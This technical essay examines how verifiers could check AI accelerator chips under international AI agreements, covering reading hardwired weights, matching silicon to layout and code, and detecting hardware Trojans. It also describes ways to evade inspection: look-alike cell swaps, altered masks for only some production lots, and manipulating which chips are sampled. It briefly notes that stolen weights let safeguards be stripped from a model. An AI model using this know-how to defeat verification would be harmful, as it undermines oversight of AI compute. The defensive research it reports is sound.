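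Published work on stealing models from hardware has mostly concerned running chips. Potluri and Koushanfar sorted the papers they found on both attacks and defences. Side channels, such as a chip's power draw, accounted for 54% of the work, and fault injection, which disturbs a chip while it computes, accounted for 7%. Obfuscation made up 12%, and the remaining 27% fell under other headings.

One would expect this if most chips receive their weights from outside, because anyone who wants the model then has to observe the chip while it is using the weights.

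Nearly two thirds of the work in the survey concerns hardware that performs operations one after another, like the small processors in fitness trackers. Current commercial accelerators perform thousands at once, and Potluri and Koushanfar call this a significant gap between what researchers have studied and what needs studying.

Their count of the literature ends in 2023, more than two years before Taalas announced HC1, so it can't show whether anyone has since recovered a language model from a hardwired chip. A thief would have little reason to extract Llama from the chip, because the original is free and better than the chip's version. A researcher might still try it as a demonstration, and could easily check the result against the public weights. Because HC1 is made on a 6 nm process, such a project would be among the most advanced in the field.

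### Comparing a fixed model with an approved one

A hardwired chip's netlist contains the model, which is useful to a verifier. If an agreement allowed a company to run only one approved model in a certain data centre, and the chips there were hardwired, a verifier could in principle compare the weights in a sample chip with the approved ones. A match would show that the chip contains the approved model, and the chip would presumably be useless for training a new one. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for the read-only memory that holds a chip's first firmware. It is unclear whether anyone has worked out such a scheme for a model's weights.

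The verifier would need the prover's cooperation. Reading the weights requires knowing the encoding, which for HC1 is a trade secret, and the verifier would also have to know the rounding rule. If the permitted values are multiples of 0.05, the weights 0.137 and 0.148 both become 0.15, and nobody can tell from the chip which was the original weight. The verifier therefore has to compare the chip with the compressed model. The body that approves the model should test that version too, because tests of the original would not reveal what the compression had changed.

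A verifier needs only a small sample of the weights to tell whether a chip contains the approved model or an entirely different one. If all eight values of a three-bit weight were equally common, an unrelated model would match the approved one in about one position out of eight, or around 125 in a sample of 1,000. The approved model would match in nearly all 1,000. Real weights are mostly close to zero, which makes chance matches more common, but the two models would still be easy to tell apart even if the netlist had errors.

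Small changes are much harder to find. Suppose somebody altered 1,000 of the 8 billion weights before manufacture. A random sample of one million positions would contain, on average,

1,000 × 1 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125

altered weights, and the chance of catching at least one would be only about 12%. The verifier would have to check about 24 million positions for a 95% chance. Errors in the netlist would make this harder, because each altered weight would be hidden among many that the software had simply misread. But the verifier has the approved weights and knows what to expect at every position, so they can go back to the images wherever the two disagree.

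A much cheaper test would leave the chip intact and compare its answers to some prompts with those of the approved model running on an ordinary computer. Bajic says that HC1 is fully digital, so an exact simulation should produce the same numbers every time. A memristor array computes with analogue currents, so small deviations are normal. Even on a digital chip, the test covers only the prompts that the verifier tries, and a model altered to misbehave on one rare phrase would probably pass. A complete comparison of the weights would cover that case too.

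The low-rank adapters in the SRAM are a bigger problem, since they can change the model's behaviour without changing a single fixed weight. For an input *x* and a fixed table of weights *W*, a chip with an adapter computes

*y* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

where *A* and *B* are two much smaller tables that the owner can replace. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With 16 rows in *A* and 16 columns in *B*, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. That can be enough to train a model for a new purpose. *AI baked into silicon*, a newsletter article on the safety of hardwired models, compares this with open-weight models, which users can fine-tune to remove their safeguards.

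A verifier who had confirmed every weight in *W* would therefore still need to know what *A* and *B* contained while the chip was running. They would have to rely on logs or attestation for that, as they would with a GPU. The netlist could show how much SRAM is available for adapters and which parts of the model the adapters can affect. A designer could make verification easier by leaving out the adapters, but the product would be less useful.

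A chip without adapters would keep running the approved model for as long as the chip worked, even if the approval turned out to be a mistake. *AI baked into silicon* notes that the manufacturer cannot use an update to fix a flaw or a dangerous capability, or revoke anyone's access. If inspectors withdrew their approval, somebody would have to find and remove the chips.

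## Checking a manufactured chip against its claimed design

A verifier who has the approved weights of a hardwired model knows what to expect at every position on the chip. If the prover discloses the chip's layout, the verifier also knows what to expect throughout the circuit, and only has to check that each gate matches the layout instead of identifying it from scratch.

A layout file gives the verifier the position and type of every cell and the path of every wire, which someone recovering a netlist without one must work out from unlabelled shapes. If the prover also discloses the code, the verifier has its names and module boundaries too.

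Imaging errors also matter less. If a speck of dust seems to join two wires, the image differs from the layout at a known position, so an analyst knows where to look again.

But a dishonest prover could disclose the layout of a different chip, the right layout with the wrong code, or code that already contains the function they want to hide.

### Three questions

According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier has to establish separately that the silicon matches the claimed layout, that the layout matches the claimed circuit, and that the claimed circuit has no backdoors.

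| Question | What the verifier examines | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the silicon match the layout? | Images of the chip and the layout file | Agreement at every cell and wire, once analysts have explained the false alarms |
| Does the layout match the circuit? | The layout file and the netlist or RTL | A netlist extracted from the file, with a proof that it is equivalent to the claimed circuit |
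| Is the circuit free of backdoors? | The netlist or RTL | Code review, tests and proofs that the circuit has certain properties |

Take the gate that lets an accelerator's main processor start only if its firmware has a valid signature. In Verilog, it could be this line:

```
assign start = signature_ok & start_request;
```

If the factory builds a different gate, the images will disagree with the layout. If the wrong gate is already in the layout file, the images and the layout will agree, and the verifier has to compare the layout with the code to find the fault. The code itself might instead contain this line:

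```
assign start = start_request;
```

A chip can match its layout, and the layout can match the design code, even if the processor starts without a valid signature. To notice this flaw, someone has to read the code and know what it should do.

Any of these faults would be a hardware Trojan if somebody had introduced it to cause harm. Trojans could leak information or shut down a chip on command. They are usually tiny and inactive in ordinary use, so routine tests tend to miss them. A software update cannot remove them from a finished chip.

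### Forty planted changes

Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well analysts can compare silicon with a layout. They saw a lack of public case studies that described the whole process and released the data. They studied four digital chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. The team had both the chips and the design files because one member, Thorben Moos, had designed several chips for his doctorate.

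The team could not alter finished chips, so Moos changed the design files instead, which creates the same kind of mismatch, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The rest of the team then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

Each chip had ten changes. According to the dataset's description, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022), four of the changes involved filler cells, which fill the gaps between logic cells and compute nothing. The other six replaced one logic cell with another of the same size. The team had to find 40 changes in total among 3,410,580 cells.

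The researchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip and imaged only the lowest layer, which contains the cells. For the 65 nm chip, this took 4,225 images. The assembled picture was slightly distorted, so the software warped the coordinates in the design file to match it before cropping out the image of each cell.

The software then looked for vias, which appear as bright spots, wherever the file listed a filler cell. For the logic cells, it compared one reference cell of each type with every other cell that had the same label. For instance, a NOR gate labelled as a NAND gate looks different from the real NAND gates.

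This comparison needs little information about the design. The published files contain only cell outlines with anonymous labels, and no wires. A prover might be more willing to disclose this information than a full layout. However, the method only shows whether cells with the same label look alike. The verifier would still need a trustworthy reference for each cell type to know whether the label was right.

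Puschner and colleagues report these results:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area searched (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Filler-cell changes found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Logic-cell changes found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
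| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were exchanged logic cells on the 28 nm chip, which also had most of the 517 false alarms. Dust or debris affected 161 cells. At 28 nm, a speck or hair can cover a whole row.

These are good results for chips of this size. But each chip had only six exchanged logic cells, so the results give only a rough idea of how often the method would miss one. The changes were also at random positions, and a real adversary would presumably choose them more carefully.

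An AI accelerator is far larger than the 28 nm chip. At the same pace, one microscope would take more than three years to image the cell layer of a single Rubin GPU computing die (about 800 square millimetres). The finer features of a 3 nm chip would probably slow imaging further, though several microscopes could share the work.

There would also be more false alarms. The 28 nm chip had one for roughly every 4,100 cells. If the Rubin GPU has about 84 billion gates, the same rate would produce around 21 million. Checking each for ten seconds would take 57,000 hours, or a year's work for about 29 people. A government could afford that many staff, provided the false alarm rate was not much higher at 3 nm.

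The experiment also tested only changes to cells, not to the wires in the metal layers above them. From an image of the cell layer, a verifier could confirm that the gate producing *start* is an AND gate, but not whether its output reaches the processor. To check that, the verifier has to delayer the chip and compare the metal layers as well.

### Cells that look alike

The researchers hoped that better images would help at 28 nm. Steffen Becker, one of the team's leaders, pointed to microscopes designed for chips and to clean rooms that keep out dust. But the 28 nm chip had both the poorest images and the smallest cells, so the experiment could not show which caused the misses.

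Dorschel and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original study, reanalysed the images to find out. For each type of cell, they combined the via positions from up to 50 examples. Dust on one example has little effect, because a real via appears in most of them. They compared cell types of the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias in matching positions. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

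The new method also changes the rule for raising an alarm. The original software flagged any cell that matched its label poorly, while the new method flags a cell only if it matches another type better. A stray bright spot makes a cell match every type less well, so the spot is less likely to trigger an alarm.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between types | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
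| Pairs of types with identical via patterns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Exchanged logic cells found, original method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Exchanged logic cells found, new method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms, original method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms, new method | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 exchanged logic cells, including the three that the original had missed, so better software was enough to detect those three. The paper states that false alarms fell on three of the four chips, but its figures show a decrease only on the 90 and 28 nm chips. On the 65 nm chip, the software mistook thousands of bright artefacts for vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using the two methods together because they tend to fail for different reasons.

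The perfect score does not cover cells with identical via patterns, because none of the planted changes happened to involve them. The method mostly failed when the researchers tested whether it could tell such cells apart. Nearly all of these pairs are logical opposites, such as XOR and XNOR. In a simulated processor design, the researchers confirmed that an undetected swap of this kind could defeat the protection of privileged programs.

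A sharper image of the same kind would not distinguish two cells that have their vias in the same places. Imaging the lowest metal layer might distinguish some pairs, but the researchers expect little or no visible difference between opposites such as XOR and XNOR. By the paper's counts, the nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nm account for only about 9,600 cells, or 0.7% of the chip. But a verifier who needs to rule out a Trojan cannot ignore them, and a security module may contain some of them.

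Dorschel and colleagues limit their claim to these images and their own methods of processing them. Some microscope techniques reveal how the manufacturer treated the silicon chemically, which could distinguish some cells, but imaging a whole die this way would be expensive and difficult. The researchers did not test whether electrical measurements would reveal an exchange. They also considered only exchanges between cells from the same library, the foundry's collection of ready-made cells, and not other changes a factory could make.

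The researchers examined only one library at each node. They expect cells to be even harder to tell apart at smaller nodes, because denser layouts are more regular. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the libraries used for current accelerators.

The researchers suggest that designers of high-assurance chips tell the design software not to use the look-alike cells, since other cells can do the same job. A factory could still insert one, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. When the researchers excluded all nine types from a small 28 nm processor, the overhead was 0.013% in area, 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power. They also want foundries to make every cell in future libraries visibly different from the others.

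An AI agreement could require this for new accelerators, and a verifier could check the disclosed layout for forbidden cells. It would not help with existing accelerators.

### When the designer is also a suspect

Both studies assume that the designer is honest. A company sends its layout to an outside factory, then compares the chips it gets back with its own layout file to find out whether anybody changed the design along the way. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly exclude disloyal employees at the design company, compromised design software and malicious circuit blocks from other suppliers.

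Under an AI agreement, a government might coordinate the whole supply chain. Baker and colleagues consider a case in which the designer, the factory, the cloud provider and the chips' users all collude against the verifier. The verifier then can't trust the layout file, because it comes from one of the colluding parties. Even a perfect match between silicon and layout would show only that the factory had followed its instructions, which could themselves be malicious.

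*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, ranks combinations of colluding parties by how serious a Trojan threat they pose. A conspiracy of the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator, who combines circuit blocks from different suppliers, scores 10 out of 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer is more dangerous than the manufacturer because the designer knows the circuit best, while the manufacturer has to alter a finished layout, which is easier to detect.

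The scores are judgements, and Rekhi and colleagues intend them only as a ranking. Still, the ranking suggests that the best-tested kind of check, which compares a chip with an honest designer's layout, addresses the lesser threat.

A dishonest designer also creates problems that imaging cannot detect. Designers normally hold the key that signs firmware updates, so even a chip with a flawless circuit would accept a malicious update from them. Baker and colleagues propose a way to revoke such keys.

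Attestation has a similar weakness because the verifier compares a measurement of the chip's firmware with a reference value that usually comes from the designer. If the designer supplies the value for malicious firmware, that firmware will pass the check. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier create the reference value together, by simulating a proper start-up on equipment that protects the prover's secrets.

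It would be hard to secretly add a Trojan by changing an existing chip's masks. One of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed, who had worked in chip manufacturing, said that many people in the company would normally know about such a change. It requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. These controls help less if the Trojan was in the design from the start, because the factory then has nothing unusual to approve.

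If the factory is in a country the verifier trusts, inspectors could watch the chips being made. This would provide separate evidence that the silicon matches the layout, but they would still have to check the layout against the code.

### Why matching the layout to the code is unsolved

Baker and colleagues call the open problem of matching a scanned layout to its code "hardware design attestation." Despite the name, the verifier works out from the evidence whether the two match, rather than relying on a report signed by the chip.

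The problem is open partly because few people have needed to solve it. Design companies check their own layouts before manufacture, and their customers generally trust them to do so. When Baker and colleagues compiled their list in early 2025, most of the problems on it had received little or no research. Several of the security experts they interviewed said such a broad conspiracy was different from the threats they usually considered.

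The check is also technically difficult because the scan contains errors and the design software has changed the circuit too much for the verifier to match the code to the cells line by line.

It helps to divide the task into two steps. The verifier can first compare the shapes in the scan with those in the disclosed layout and investigate each disagreement. They can then extract the netlist from the layout file, which has no dust or damage, and use equivalence checking to compare the netlist with the code.

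An honest prover can make the second step much easier by listing which flip-flops in the layout correspond to which stored bits in the code. The proof then only has to cover the starting state and a single clock cycle. The verifier doesn't have to trust the list, because a wrong one makes the proof fail and cannot make two different circuits appear equivalent. This would still be a very large job for a chip the size of an accelerator.

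A successful proof covers only the logic. Baker and colleagues add that the layout must contain no analogue additions, which are components that affect the chip electrically but do not appear in a list of gates. The verifier therefore has to account for every shape in the layout, including those the extraction software ignores.

The verifier could instead run the design software again on the disclosed code and compare the resulting layout with the prover's. Identical files would be strong evidence that the layout came from the code.

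But Baker and colleagues warn that the software may produce a different layout each time. Finding the best position for billions of cells is impractical, so the software searches for a good arrangement using many processors at once, and small differences in timing can lead it to a different, equally good one. The half adder's XOR gate might be to the left of its AND gate in one run and to the right in the next. Both layouts would be correct, but comparing the files would show differences almost everywhere.

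Repeating the process also takes a lot of computing power. Baker and colleagues cite Amazon Web Services' figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel on a single modern design. The verifier would need the same software version, settings and cell library as the designer, and a record of any changes engineers made by hand. The verifier would also have to trust the software, which could add something to the circuit.

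A second run would be more useful if the software were fully repeatable and the designer kept complete records. It would still only check the layout against the code, so the verifier would have to examine the silicon and look for backdoors in the code separately.

### Looking for backdoors in the claimed circuit

A search for backdoors has no reference to compare the circuit with, so the verifier needs to decide what the circuit should never do, then look for ways it might. For the processor that checks firmware signatures, one rule is that *start* must never be 1 when *signature_ok* is 0. A formal verification tool can prove this for every possible input. The tool would expose the line of code that ignores the signature, but its proof would not cover a second way to start the processor through a different wire.

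Proving that nothing is wrong anywhere in a circuit would require specifying everything it is allowed to do. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) notes that this is realistic only for restricted kinds of design, and that such methods cannot prove a whole chip free of Trojans.

Writing good rules is slow because engineers first have to identify what needs protecting. On an AI accelerator, that includes the model's weights, the intermediate results of its computations and the control circuits. Hasan and colleagues survey language-model tools that draft lists of threats, tests and formal rules. They stress that engineers should rely on the tools' output only when simulation or formal proof supports it.

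A flaw can be hard to classify. For example, the module tested in NVIDIA's public accelerator design does not check who is sending a request. This could be an oversight, or the designers may have expected another circuit to do the checking. The distinction may not matter much to a verifier, since a prover could exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one.

Popryho and colleagues use a method that needs neither rules nor a trusted copy. Their software rewrites a netlist using only two-input AND gates and inversions, then learns which connections are typical of that chip. It ranks the gates by how unusual their connections are, so an analyst can inspect the most suspicious first. In one test circuit with 1,017 gates in this form, six belonged to a Trojan, and the highest-ranked of these was 34th on the list.

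The largest test circuit had 9.87 million gates, of which 171 belonged to planted Trojans. The top 10% of the list contained all but 17 of these, but that is still 987,000 gates, or about 6,400 for every Trojan gate included. An analyst might not have to find every Trojan gate, because one suspicious gate can lead to the others.

Averaged over 14 circuits, the top 10% contained 60% of the Trojan gates, but on one circuit it contained only 10%, no better than picking gates at random. The standard benchmarks also lacked the built-in test circuits found in many real chips. These circuits can look as unusual as Trojans. Popryho and colleagues recommend removing them before the analysis, but a verifier who suspects the designer would have to inspect them too.

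The running time grew roughly in proportion to circuit size, so the method might work on much larger chips. By the earlier rough count, the Rubin GPU has more than 8,000 times as many gates as the largest test circuit. An analyst also can't stop at any point on the list and know that the remaining gates are safe.

Baker and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on a small part of the chip. A module that handles only security could have a simple, public design, which outside experts could attack and formal tools could check much more thoroughly than a whole accelerator. Many of the security experts they interviewed favoured such modules. Baker and colleagues say that leading AI chips do not have them, and that NVIDIA's GPUs instead use a processor with broader duties. They also list developing suitable modules and getting them into leading AI chips as open problems.

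## From one destroyed sample to the chips in use

Delayering destroys a chip, so a verifier has to draw conclusions about the chips running AI models from samples that are no longer in use. Even if a sample's silicon perfectly matches its claimed design, how far that result applies to the other chips depends on how the verifier chose the samples and on what has happened to the other chips since.

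### How many chips to destroy

Suppose that somebody has altered a fraction *f* of a large stock of chips, and that an examination recognises an altered chip with probability *d*. A randomly drawn chip reveals the alteration with probability *fd*, because it has to be an altered chip and the analysts have to notice. If the verifier draws *n* chips, the probability that none of them reveals it is (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

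1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

With *f* = 1% and *d* = 1, a sample of 299 chips gives 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 95%.

| Share of chips altered (*f*) | Chance of recognising one (*d*) | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 29 |
| 1% | 1 | 299 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, the verifier needs about 3 ÷ *fd* chips. The size of the stock does not appear in the formula, so 299 chips are enough for a stock of 100,000 or ten million. If the verifier finds no alteration in those 299 chips, some chips in the stock could still be altered. The sample would probably have revealed an alteration present in at least 1% of the stock, which is 1,000 chips in the smaller stock and 100,000 in the larger.

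Whether that is good enough depends on what a cheater could do with fewer altered chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a proposed security processor that would check what an AI chip does. They expect that breaking rules on model development would require compromising a large number of devices. Breaking rules on fine-tuning or deployment might take only a few, and smuggling out a powerful model might take just one, which no realistic sample would find among 100,000 chips.

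A cheater who needs a fixed number of chips is also harder to catch if they own more chips in total. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculates this effect for inspections that leave the chips intact. The chips would occasionally log a trace of the weights held in their memory, and inspectors would look for at least one chip that had taken part in a forbidden training run. A run of about 10²⁵ operations would occupy 314 H100s for a year. For a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors would have to check 771 chips a year if the prover owned 100,000, but about 77,200 if the prover owned ten million.

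Shavit expects one inspector to handle at least 1,000 chips a year, so reading logs on that scale is feasible, but delayering 77,200 accelerators a year is not. Delayering is better suited to finding a change that affects all or a substantial share of the chips of a certain type.

### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that chips are chosen at random from a large stock and that the results are independent. Detection is slightly more likely with a small stock, because the verifier never draws the same chip twice. If ten chips out of 1,000 are altered, a verifier who samples 299 has a 97% chance of finding at least one, slightly higher than the formula gives.

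A factory could alter only some of its chips by using a separate mask for part of a batch, as Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*. An analyst who destroys a few chips therefore cannot conclude that the rest are unaltered. This is worthwhile for the factory only if the benefit outweighs the cost of the extra masks. Replacing a few masks would cost less than the roughly $30 million for a full set, so a government might consider it cheap.

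A separate mask can make *f* very small, but it also groups the altered chips together. Suppose a stock consists of 100 production lots of equal size, and the factory used the altered mask for one of them. A verifier who draws 299 chips from the whole stock has a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If they take all 299 from three lots to save effort, the chance falls to 3%.

The analysts' mistakes may not be independent either. With *d* = 0.5, the formula assumes that each altered chip has its own 50% chance of being recognised. This is roughly true when dust causes the mistakes, but look-alike cells affect every altered chip in the same way. If there is a 50% chance that the factory swapped two cells that look identical under the microscope, then either every altered chip is recognisable or none is, and examining more chips cannot raise the chance of detection above 50%.

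Because dust can also cause false alarms, a verifier might want to see the same difference in two chips before accusing anyone. If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 299 has only an 80% chance of including at least two of them, and the verifier needs a sample of 473 to raise that chance to 95%.

These numbers are valid only if the prover has no influence over which chips are sampled. A prover who selects the samples, or can swap them on the way to the laboratory, can ensure that the verifier receives only sound chips, however many it asks for.

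### Drawing the sample

Several proposals for AI agreements include selecting chips at random for inspection. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could examine the selected chips under strict information security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies random selection to a separate security processor. The processor's design would be published, and anyone could compare it with scans of randomly selected chips.

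Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test about one in every 1,000 finished devices, perhaps imaging only some of these in detail. If a factory produced 1,000 altered devices, the probability that none would be sampled is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Inspectors would therefore have a 63% chance of sampling at least one, but they would still have to recognise the alteration. If only detailed imaging could reveal it, and the laboratory imaged one in ten sampled devices, the chance of imaging an altered device would be about 10%.

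Aarne and Petrie therefore want to supplement the sample with representatives of the main blocs in the factory and a random process to decide which testing facility receives which chips. Customers would also receive a random mix of devices, so someone who had arranged for an altered batch could not simply buy all of it. This mixing would be less useful against a government that controlled both the factory and its customers.

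Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors at the factory could examine some chips midway through production. An unfinished chip has fewer layers to remove, which could save a lot of work. The inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody altered the chips in the remaining steps. They could perhaps do this by staying in the factory permanently, an option Wasil and colleagues also consider.

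For chips already in a data centre, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes that every chip have a unique identifier. Inspectors would name a random sample, and the operator would have to produce those exact chips so that inspectors could check them for tampering. An operator might claim that the requested chips had just been shipped elsewhere, so Baker suggests that each site keep the chips it receives for a minimum period. Baker also warns that random sampling works well only when there are many non-compliant items and the compliant ones do not vastly outnumber them.

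Both sides need to trust the random selection of chips. The prover may fear that the verifier will pick chips to learn secrets, and the verifier may fear that the prover can predict the choice. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) generate random numbers for a network device with a coin-flip protocol, in which both parties contribute to the number and neither can determine it alone. The same method could select chips from a list if the prover submitted the complete list first.

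### Faster scans and smaller ones

One microscope working at the pace of the 28 nm experiment would take about 2,000 years to image just the cell layer of 299 Rubin GPUs, which have two computing dies each. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that delayering might be too slow to find a Trojan in time and describe three ways to divide the work.

A laboratory could take many copies of the chip, strip each one down to a different layer and image all the layers at once. It needs several samples of each layer anyway to remove noise, and it could process those together. It could also divide a single layer among many electron beams. Machines that write masks for chip factories already use 260,000 beams each.

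Baker and colleagues concede that this would be expensive, because it requires more equipment, some of it more advanced, and destroys more chips. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so a full set of images could destroy 100 copies. At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, 299 chips would cost about $9 million, and 299 sets of 100 would cost about $900 million.

Combining layers from different copies also weakens the search for a small number of altered chips. If an alteration is visible in only one of 100 layers, the laboratory will see it in an altered chip only if it used that chip for that layer. This reduces *d* to 1/100, and the verifier needs about 30,000 chips to find an alteration in 1% of the stock. The method works much better for a change that the factory made to every chip, because one set of 100 copies would show it.

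Baker and colleagues' other suggestion, scanning only a security module, would save far more time. If the module took up 1% of the chip's area, scanning would take one microscope 20 years instead of 2,000, or 20 microscopes one year. However, the module could still be a decoy.

Scanning only part of each chip saves imaging only if the verifier knows which part matters. If the verifier scanned a random 1% of each chip, an alteration in one spot would have a 1 in 100 chance of falling within the scanned area, so the verifier would need 100 times as many chips and would save no imaging.

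Ashok and colleagues hope to supplement destructive analysis with a nondestructive test that could be used on every chip. They used a diamond sensor to image the magnetic fields that electric currents produce in a working chip. Software then grouped the images without labels showing which came from altered circuits. The researchers tested this method on an FPGA with its packaging removed, configuring it with and without Trojans. They could detect Trojans whose trigger circuit made up as little as 0.5% of the total logic.

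On a Rubin GPU, 0.5% would be about 420 million gates, far more than a useful Trojan would have to contain. With a more sensitive version, a verifier could measure a chip before delayering it and, if the silicon matched the design, use the measurement as a reference for the chips they leave intact.

### Keeping track of the other chips

According to Ashok and colleagues, nobody can insert a Trojan into a chip's circuit after the chip has been manufactured and packaged. But the prover could replace the whole chip, or someone could swap a die inside the package. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, includes die swapping and concludes that no single method of checking design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

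The verifier therefore needs a continuous record of where the chips have been, starting before the sample is drawn. Otherwise the prover could add altered chips to the stock after the laboratory had finished. Baker proposes video surveillance in storage, in transit and in data centres, with inspectors at the factory exits to look for undeclared shipments. Wasil and colleagues cite the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check numbered seals on nuclear material for signs of tampering.

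Aarne and Petrie add that devices could log when they are switched on and off, so the owner would have to explain any gap in which someone might have tampered with them. Broken devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction. This would stop an owner from reporting a working chip as scrap and moving it to a secret data centre.

An inspector also has to know that the chip they are examining is the one on the list. In Shavit's scheme, the inspector compares the chip's serial number with the one requested. A match also shows that the prover has not secretly sold the chip. But Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not secure against an adversary, who could presumably copy one onto another chip. They suggest a secret key inside each chip, or a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives an identity from tiny random differences between chips. The verifier would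 have to include the circuits behind either method in the destructive examination.

Shavit expects most physical attacks on a chip to leave damage that the owner would find hard to hide from an inspector, especially if the packaging is designed to show tampering. Inspectors could look for this damage on site, or the owner could remove the storage drives and send the chips to a neutral location. The inspection doesn't destroy the chips, so inspectors can repeat it as often as they like.

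### New firmware on the same silicon

A chip's owner can change its behavior by installing new firmware, even if the chip stays in its rack with its seal intact. In Shavit's proposal, chips would therefore accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which would sign only versions that keep the required logs.

The chip has to refuse to go back to older firmware, because the manufacturer may have signed it before the logging rule existed. Scher and Thiergart say that NVIDIA's H100 appears to have such protection, but that it is probably not secure enough for this purpose. A prover could also run the old firmware for months and install the new version shortly before an inspection. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that each chip prove remotely, at an earlier date, that it has been updated.

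Baker and colleagues look for ways to show that the approved firmware has been running the whole time. The verifier could send the chip queries at random moments and require very quick answers, although this may be impossible if the data centre is cut off from outside networks for security. Electricity meters could help show that the chip has been running continuously. An update could also remove the option to switch off the signature check at start-up, but manufacturers who tried this left exploitable flaws.

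Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid relying on the chips. Their device would record a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre, and the prover would later have to produce the data behind randomly chosen fingerprints. By the same sampling formula, if 0.1% of the records were falsely reported, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Unlike reverse engineering a chip, checking a record does not destroy it. But the method covers only the connections the device monitors, so inspectors would still have to make sure there were no others.

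*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off their chips when no available method gives enough assurance about how those chips are being used. Inspectors or another approved method would continually confirm that the chips stayed off.

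## How the same work can expose secrets

An inspector who images an accelerator to count its multipliers also photographs everything else on the die. The images remain useful after the inspection, and the inspector may work for a rival government. So even a prover that follows every rule can have good reason to keep inspectors away from its chips.

### What an inspector could learn

| What the inspector could learn | Who would suffer | Whether anyone could undo the harm |
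|---|---|---|
| The accelerator's design | The company that designed it | No, though the design loses value as newer chips appear |
| A secret key that every copy shares | Everyone who relies on those chips | Partly, if the maker can revoke the key |
| The identity key of one destroyed chip | Almost nobody | Yes, by striking that chip off the list of genuine ones |
| A weakness in updatable firmware | Everyone who uses the chips | Yes, with an update, unless an attacker gets there first |
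| A weakness in the circuit | Everyone who uses the chips | Only by replacing the chips or working around the flaw |
| A model built into the chip | The developer, and possibly the public | No |

How much a designer would lose depends on what its rivals already have. Baker and colleagues cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the design of leading AI chips, which would limit the damage from showing it to inspectors. This may not reassure a company whose designs haven't been stolen. But to copy a chip, a rival would also need a factory capable of making it.

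Revoking a key stops other machines from accepting it, but anyone who recorded old encrypted messages and later obtains the key can still read them.

A government that finds a weakness during an inspection may prefer not to disclose it. Baker and colleagues note that better AI security could make it harder to use cyber intelligence for verification, so the flaw might be more useful to the verifier if it is left unrepaired. An agreement could require inspectors to report every flaw, but it would be hard to prove that they had withheld one.

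In a hardwired-model chip, the circuit contains the weights. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) presents burning weights into silicon as the most radical of three ways to protect them, because the model becomes inseparable from the hardware. This stops people from copying the weights as a file, but it doesn't stop them from reading the weights from the circuit.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why stolen weights could also harm the public. Someone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards with relatively few training examples, keep its full abilities and share the result. A clever prompt may trick a model into giving a few unsafe answers, but it doesn't give the user an unrestricted copy.

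### Protections that also hinder inspectors

Designers can make chips harder to reverse engineer, but most of their methods work against honest inspectors too.

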